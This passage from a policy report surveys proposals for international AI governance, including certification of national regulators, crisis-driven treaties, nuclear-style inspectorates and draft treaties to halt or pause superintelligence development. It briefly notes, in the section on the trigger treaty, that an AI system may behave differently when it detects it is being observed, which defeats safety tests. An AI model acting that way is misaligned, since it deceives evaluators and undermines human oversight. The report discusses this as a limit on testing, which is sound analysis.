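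Leicht also doubts that an agreement could survive the time it takes to negotiate. The AI Act began as technical market regulation. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had worked out the compromises, and the law almost failed. Governments negotiating a treaty could change their minds in the same way, and at different times.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

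Trager and colleagues propose a way to combine national law with an agreement. Their plan covers only civilian AI and would work as follows:

1. A group of governments founds an International AI Organization. In a shorter account, Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin.
2. The organisation sets minimum standards for national regulation. For example, a country might have to require licences for training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations and for running a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
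3. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
4. The organisation examines whether the country has passed the law and can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other things needed to build AI.
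6. After a transition period, the organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification.

The last step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions. Punishing a rule-breaker costs money, so each country would prefer others to do it. Under this plan, a country that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. To avoid enforcing the rules, it would have to persuade the other members to change them.

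Certifying countries also keeps foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories, since American and Chinese officials would each supervise their own country's companies. A poorer country without a technical agency could ask the organisation to check its companies. The UN's civil aviation agency already works partly this way. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to help fix the safety problems.

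Trager and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the trade bans could collapse. To write good standards, the organisation might need to know technical secrets that companies and governments want to protect. The great powers also have less in common on AI regulation than on aviation or stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The import ban would be hard to apply. The Montreal Protocol bans imports of CFCs from countries outside it, but in 1993 its members decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. A car designed with help from an uncertified model poses the same difficulty, because no one could tell from the finished car which model the engineers used.

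The plan also depends on who joins first. The United States would not qualify today because it has no licensing law for frontier models. A group that started without it would have to give up most of the best models, while American companies would lose only part of their market. Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. The Bletchley summit came ten weeks after they published the plan, and three years later no group of governments has founded such an organisation.

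### Crisis first

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding limits on frontier AI are nearly impossible under present conditions. They expect an opening only after a "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock that forces leaders to decide quickly, makes it harder for opponents to block them, and makes doing nothing look worse than cooperating. Leicht also expects agreements to be narrow reactions to particular events. He compares them to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia, but did not last.

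The standard precedent is Chernobyl. A reactor at the nuclear plant there, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the world only two days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires countries to warn others about a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other makes it easier to send help.

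The negotiators could work this fast because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. After the disaster, rules on how to run reactors safely were harder to agree on than a duty to share information. Governments did not adopt a safety treaty until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared three later crises:

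| Crisis | What helped or hindered cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed in all major economies, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks already had emergency powers | A new Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on bank capital, with little say for poorer countries |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but no international body was responsible | Stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms, but few new international rules |
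| COVID-19 | Governments disputed the origin of the disease, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines | Little lasting international machinery |

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms all the major powers, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. By this standard, a banking collapse caused by AI would be a better basis for cooperation than an epidemic started with a model's help, because governments could argue for years about where the epidemic began, as they have with COVID-19.

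The American and Chinese agreement on an incident channel and the White House Accord followed the AI incidents of 2026, but neither created a legal duty. This is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues would predict, because most of the incidents harmed single organisations. It also exposes a weakness in their theory, since supporters can always say that a crisis with little effect was too small. Binding rules do not always need a disaster, since the EU passed the AI Act and the Council of Europe completed its treaty without one.

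Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan for anyone who fears a permanent loss of control, because nobody could write better rules afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend it, and they call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" to an agreement beforehand.

### What Chatham House wants governments to prepare

The first proposal is to draft agreements before anyone needs them. An American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate, existed years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. A draft agreement on AI should have separate parts, so that leaders facing a biological attack could adopt the relevant part without settling every other dispute. It should also contain red lines that trigger agreed steps, such as a duty to report that someone has used AI to design a biological weapon.

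Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, enough money, and direct access to political leaders. Each government would decide in advance which events would allow it to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, and courts would guard against abuse. The international network of institutes could host rapid-response teams. Officials could talk over private lines between governments, away from public pressure.

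Companies would build circuit breakers, which stop a model from producing certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which pause or shut down a whole system. They would also agree with their competitors on how to share information in an emergency. Governments would rehearse crises and plan joint investigations so they could agree on what caused a crisis before rumours spread. Regional centres and shared laboratories would help countries that cannot investigate an AI failure themselves.

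Most of these steps take less effort than a treaty and are useful even if no great crisis comes. The institutes' network is a more doubtful choice, because China does not belong to it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting with teams from allied countries, which would be quicker. But if a Chinese model caused the crisis, China might refuse to admit a team of American allies, and many governments might not believe the team's findings. The UN's scientific panel has members from both China and the United States, but it has no investigators.

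Governments have made little progress on emergency plans, though the channel between Washington and Beijing is a start. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online tracker that predates the UN panel's work, lists no international initiative on emergency response.

### One central body or many?

Whichever step comes first, governments also have to choose between one organisation for AI and several. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. The table summarises the trade-offs they found.

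| Issue | One central body | Many bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Its rules can shape other institutions, as those of the World Trade Organization (WTO) do | They may work against each other |
| Cost of taking part | One set of meetings and experts | Poorer countries and campaigners struggle to attend everything |
| Speed | Slow to set up | A small group can act sooner |
| Failure | One bad design or successful lobbying campaign affects everything | Others can continue if one fails |
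| Strictness | Strict rules tend to keep countries out | Countries can join the parts they accept |
| Choice of forum | Harder to avoid | States can get around a blocked forum or escape a strict one |
| Coordination | Easier under one mandate | Can develop without a central authority, but may take decades |

Trade talks show how slow international agreement can be. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut. Agreements can also be made less strict to suit one country. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most legal duties so that an American president could join without Senate approval, which weakened every other country's obligations too.

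Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one could be worse, because it would use up political attention and block later attempts. They recommend watching whether the separate bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps.

Since then, governments have chosen to work through many bodies. Researchers have listed more than a hundred AI institutions and texts, and *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes a rapid spread of partly overlapping arrangements. Klein and Patrick welcome a division of labour because assessing the science, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting security each need different members. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also prefers a "distributed network of networks" to a centralised system.

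The burden on small countries is already visible. Natorski finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important AI forums. In 2027 a small country's foreign ministry will have to prepare for the UN Dialogue in New York in early May and the Geneva summit seven weeks later, as well as for WAICO's meetings if the country has joined.

The most important gap is that none of the many existing bodies can enforce a common limit on frontier models. A single organisation might not do better, because the United States and China could refuse to join it or insist on weak rules. Governments that want such a limit could have one small body enforce it and leave training, research and human rights to others.

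### Do the EU's commitments conflict?

The EU is a good test of whether overlapping commitments cause trouble, because it must enforce its own AI Act, has ratified the Council of Europe's treaty, and has supported the G20's Carolina Principles, which favour existing rules over new ones.

Two commitments conflict in the strict sense if a government cannot keep one without breaking the other. The EU can keep all of these, because the Carolina Principles are voluntary and do not involve repealing anything. Commitments can also work against each other even when a government can keep both. Cihon and colleagues give the example of HFCs, which the Montreal Protocol encouraged to protect the ozone layer. Countries could follow the ozone rules exactly and still make climate change worse by using HFCs.

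The tension between the AI Act and the Carolina Principles is milder. Software that reads X-rays must already comply with the EU's law on medical devices, and from August 2028 it may also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If an American negotiator complained of duplicate rules, the European Commission could answer that the Act covers training data and human oversight more fully than the older law does.

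There is no sign yet that the Carolina Principles have changed European law. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, more than a month before the ministers met in Chapel Hill.

Pressure from the United States could create a real conflict between EU law and the European treaty. If the EU settled a trade dispute after the treaty took effect by removing the parts of the AI Act that help people contest decisions, it would need another law with the same effect to avoid breaking the treaty. The Carolina Principles would not excuse a breach, because they are voluntary and do not release a government from a binding treaty.

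## What institutions other framings would have produced

People have proposed far more AI institutions than governments have built. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce limits. These proposals don't by themselves show that governments would have built different institutions if they had seen AI differently, for example as a kind of weapon.

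Claims about what institutions other framings would have produced are hard to check. A useful test is to change only the framing, keep the governments, companies and date the same, and ask whether anyone proposed the institution at the time and who would have blocked it. The date matters because an agency that inspects data centres makes sense to many officials in 2026 but would have made sense to few in 2019. The governments matter because an institution that needs a different American president depends on an election as well as a framing.

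An institutional design counts as a realistic alternative if someone with influence proposed it and the new framing could plausibly have won over its opponents. If the same governments would have refused it however it was described, it is imaginable but not realistic.

| If AI is like | Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon | An inspection agency | All states, above all the United States and China | Track chips, inspect data centres, report violations |
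| An aircraft | A standards and certification body | All states that trade in AI | Set standards and check national regulators |
| Climate change | A scientific panel | All states | Assess research, but not make rules |
| Particle physics | A joint laboratory | The states that pay for it | Build and study advanced models |
| A threat to jobs and equality | A labour or tax body | All states, perhaps with unions and employers | Set minimum labour standards or tax rules |

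### An inspectorate for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors measure the material and install cameras and seals. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

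A nuclear-style agency for AI would track advanced chips instead of uranium. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed an authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies release them. Guterres backed a nuclear-style agency a month later. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted the UN General Assembly to request a draft treaty for an International AI Safety Agency, according to Maas and Villalobos.

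The comparison is still popular. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. But Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that such an agency was unlikely because the spread of AI is hard to control.

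Chips are harder to find than uranium because they emit no radiation. A trained model is also easy to copy, and a thief who steals its weights can run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. But the design's weakest point is political, because the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open and keep inspectors out of their weapons programmes. An AI agency that copied this arrangement exactly would inspect data centres in Kenya but not the leading developers in California and Hangzhou.

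Influential people used the nuclear framing in 2023, and the governments with frontier developers heard the comparison but agreed to a summit rather than an international inspectorate. Neither the United States nor China has let an international body inspect its AI laboratories, so wider use of the framing would probably not have produced an inspectorate that year.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

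Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined how researchers use the comparison. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to give advice about AI, then looked through the reference lists. Hatz left out works that did not seriously examine a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation. The 43 that remained address four problem areas:

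- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the American bomb project. Toby Ord therefore doubts that a leading AI developer could count on time to solve safety problems just before building a dangerous system, since rivals would be close behind.
- **International security.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate through superintelligence would risk attacks on its data centres. Others want allied countries to restrict chips as governments restrict the material for bombs.
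- **International institutions and agreements.** Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance could become no harder than in past nuclear agreements if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.
- **Safety regulation at home.** Nuclear operators must show that certain risks stay below a set level. Several researchers want AI developers to do the same, under an expert regulator and with compulsory reports of accidents.

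Critics often reject the analogy because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is software with thousands of uses, mostly in private hands. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even when the technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, that make the differences easier to describe, and those differences show what is unlikely to work for AI. It also makes ambitious ideas respectable, because governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of atomic energy.

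This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to use the analogy in politics. A researcher can discover that inspection would fail for software, but a minister who calls for an "IAEA for AI" is usually trying to persuade people that it would work. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy because it leaves out critics who dismissed it without examining a nuclear case. And nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know what would have followed if leaders had chosen differently.

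People can also choose analogies to fit a forum they already prefer. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It praises the IAEA for combining inspections with technical help, the UN's climate panel for its scientific assessments, and the World Trade Organization for its binding arbitration. It concludes that AI needs a system centred on the UN, a position China's government shares. But the World Trade Organization is not a UN agency, so the same examples could support a different conclusion.

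### The plan that failed in 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would control the raw materials for atomic energy and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

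Hatz reports that researchers draw two main lessons from this. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, because the atomic bomb had shocked them. Support then faded as the Cold War began, governments worried about sovereignty, and secrecy made open discussion difficult. A shock can therefore lead leaders to consider a radical design, though perhaps only briefly.

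Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise fairness. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that looks like an attempt to preserve one country's lead, which is how Moscow saw the American Baruch Plan for controlling nuclear technology. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

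Some recent proposals have the same weakness as Baruch's. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules on AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one, while Altman suggested an international forum for testing. The leaders made no binding commitments. Such a coalition might work among allies, but China would have as much reason to distrust it as the Soviet Union had to distrust Baruch's proposal.

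Three months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN and asked for global cooperation, ABC News reported. The UN includes China, but the Trump administration had already said it totally rejected global governance of AI.

### A certificate, as for aircraft

Framing AI as a product leads to standards and certificates. The template is the UN's civil aviation agency, which has 193 members and audits the national regulators that approve aircraft. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries would do much the same for AI. The researcher Rumman Chowdhury proposed a stronger body for generative AI in 2023. AI companies would fund it without conditions, and it could order them to change a model or stop people from using it.

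Aviation regulators know what a safe aircraft must do, but nobody has a test that proves an AI model safe. Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not confidently assure that a model was safe. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous viruses is probably harmless in that area, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

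National regulators can also be too lenient towards their own industry. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. After the plane's second fatal crash, in 2019, China's regulator grounded it two days before the US regulator did. If each country certified its own AI companies, other countries would have to decide whether to trust the certificates.

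The product framing has already shaped one institution, the EU's AI Act, which Hatz notes draws on product-safety law. Technical standards are also less controversial than a treaty. Maas and Villalobos cite research showing that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, although their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. A world body that sets voluntary standards therefore passes the test, but one that could keep American models off the market fails it because the United States would have refused to join.

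### The panel that one government stopped

The climate model came closest to being tested, because governments proposed it and one identifiable government stood in the way. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that Canada and France wanted the G7 to establish the panel they proposed in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI.

The other G7 members agreed to go ahead with the panel, but the White House called it unnecessary bureaucracy that could hinder AI development, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts*.

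The US administration had seen the global AI partnership as a brake on innovation, but in May 2020 it decided to join as a way to compete with China. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) attributes the change to a fear that staying out would give China too much influence. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, said the partnership would help to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties.

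This is good evidence that framing can change a government's decision, but not proof, since the body had changed too. The partnership's experts worked on practical projects as well as studies, which may have worried the US government less than a panel whose findings could have led to rules.

Critics doubted that a climate-style panel would suit AI. Huw Roberts points out that nearly two decades of international assessments came before the climate panel. Climate scientists can also share measurements of the atmosphere, while AI companies decide how much outsiders learn about their models. Access to data is the weakest point of the design. The UN's scientific panel, founded in 2025, has the same problem, but its existence shows that governments could build such a panel.

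### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve European members. Its member governments share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, and its scientists publish their results. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to pool money for computing power in the same way, so that public researchers can study advanced models without depending on a company.

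Some proposals would also give the laboratory a monopoly. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested that only a Multinational AGI Consortium should train models with more than 10^24 computing operations. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10^23 operations and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. A monopoly would end the race between companies, whereas a shared research centre without one would be another competitor.

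Physicists can safely publish most of their discoveries, but a laboratory for dangerous models would have to keep secrets. That would be difficult because its members would include rivals, each of which could send staff to learn its methods and take them home. Giving the laboratory a monopoly would also require the United States and China to shut down their own companies' most advanced work.

The idea of a shared laboratory has had some success without the monopoly. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a fund for very large AI computing centres and likened the project to a CERN for AI. Europe had reason to share the cost because it had few leading developers and no frontier laboratory comparable to the American ones. A worldwide laboratory would have required contributions from the United States and China, which needed it least.

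### Jobs and inequality

If governments had treated AI mainly as a threat to workers, they could have turned to the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers vote alongside governments. It might have adopted a convention that required companies to consult staff before replacing them with AI, or to pay for retraining. Governments could also have signed a tax agreement that gave countries losing jobs to AI part of the profits that companies make elsewhere.

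Politicians have proposed national and regional versions. In 2017 the European Parliament dropped a proposal by one of its members, Mady Delvaux, to consider taxing robot owners. In 2025 the ILO's members agreed to negotiate a convention on digital platform work, including how companies use automated systems to manage workers. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) leaves out labour markets and global inequality because none of the proposals it reviews was designed for them.

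A tax would probably fail because most of the profits go to American companies. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large multinationals. In 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and the other G7 members then agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. Labour standards would meet less resistance, but the ILO cannot fine a country that ignores them. Governments would also have had little evidence to act on in 2019 or 2023, and even in 2026 AI's measured effects on employment differ greatly between countries.

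### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The weapon framing also produced two detailed designs aimed at existential risk. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until people could build such AI safely, which might take decades.

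The agreement would set limits by the number of computing operations in a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The EU's extra safety duties begin at 10^25 training operations, ten times the level at which this agreement would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another with that much computation.

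To enforce the limits, members would first have to find the world's AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and inspections. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

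By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their theoretical 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore avoid monitoring fairly easily, but using it to complete a banned training run would be difficult.

Better methods would weaken this safeguard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations now would need only 10^24 in a little over two years. If the amount fell to a sixth each year, the same drop would take about fifteen months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They think governments could monitor such research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have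 the necessary skills.

The agreement depends on several assumptions. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They also assume that progress will continue to require large numbers of specialised chips, and that the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

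### Objections to a halt

An obvious objection is that no major government wants this. Scher and colleagues admit it, but think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they suggest starting with measures to build trust. They assume that better-informed leaders would share their view of the risk, which many experts dispute.

Others would rather wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once one has, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive than limiting training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also advises against merely preparing to stop later.

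A government could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than this, and that narrow legal authority and shared international control would reduce the danger of abuse. The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely soon. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before the threat could arise.

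Inspectors may also find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, as Scher (2025) acknowledged in a talk summarised in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*. If sanctions failed, the agreement would allow members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project by other means, which could include sabotage or force, so an inspector's mistake could start a conflict.

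The draft avoids part of Baruch's mistake because it gives China an equal place on the Executive Council and would have the United States give up its lead. Other countries would have less reason to like it. India, for instance, would have to stop developing more powerful models, and two foreign governments would control the rules at least until the council expanded.

### A treaty with a trigger

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a milder version in TIME in 2024. Countries would continue to develop AI but agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training once it came "too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes would decide when that was. In the 2025 paper, Scholefield and colleagues widened the trigger to include other unacceptable risks, such as deliberate misuse, and described how the treaty would work:

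1. The institutes set a computing threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. Developers of larger models let public experts test them during training, with access to their inner workings. Approved private auditors can check the company's security and management.
3. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the government responsible makes the developer pause.
4. Governments check compliance through chip sales, cloud companies' records, satellite images and inspections.

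Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to technical experts instead of choosing a number. The proposals for international agreements that they review set it between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, so the strictest would cover training runs 10,000 times smaller than the loosest would. Most of these thresholds are lower than the EU's and the 10^26 in Biden's revoked order. Leaving the choice to experts makes the treaty easier to adapt but postpones one of the hardest negotiations.

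A more basic problem is that the trigger depends on tests that are not yet reliable enough. Barten suggested that developers could continue if they showed that the chance of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000. No existing test can measure such a small risk for a system that may behave differently when it detects that people are observing it. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing is immature and would combine it with audits and safety cases, in which a developer must argue from several kinds of evidence that its model is safe enough. This would catch careless companies but might miss a danger nobody had imagined.

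The institutes might also hesitate, because each belongs to a government that may want its companies to win, and a pause could cost those companies billions. When the paper appeared, China had no official institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. The treaty would depend on both countries' experts trusting each other's results.

Some critics consider any treaty premature. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared debating existential risk to worrying about jet engine safety in 1920. Barten replied that a single breakthrough could bring much more powerful AI within months, so the rules have to exist beforehand. Others, including Klein and Patrick, expect more from voluntary agreements because treaties take long to negotiate. Scholefield and colleagues answer that the risks are too severe and too international for voluntary rules. They concede that governments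 may respond only to actual harm, and recommend compulsory incident reports so that people can see the harm.

### Which alternatives were possible

The scientific panel passes the test most clearly, because the only G7 country that opposed it joined the resulting partnership after starting to see the partnership as part of its own competition with China. A body for voluntary technical standards and a research centre shared by countries without leading developers also pass.

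The nuclear-style inspectorate had prominent supporters in 2023, but the United States and China would have blocked it. Both would have had to admit inspectors, and they would have seen the disadvantages however AI was framed. The nuclear-era arrangement they did accept was a channel for reporting incidents, which leaves each country in control of what it reveals. The two countries would also have blocked a laboratory with a monopoly.

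The two treaties against existential risk are not plausible alternative histories, because their supporters published them when the American government was moving away from international rules. They could still matter after a shock like the one that led governments to consider Baruch's plan, and the conditional treaty would have an advantage because several countries already have institutes that test models. A global labour or tax body for AI is the least realistic of these designs, because no government backed it at the important moments and the country that would have paid the most could have refused.
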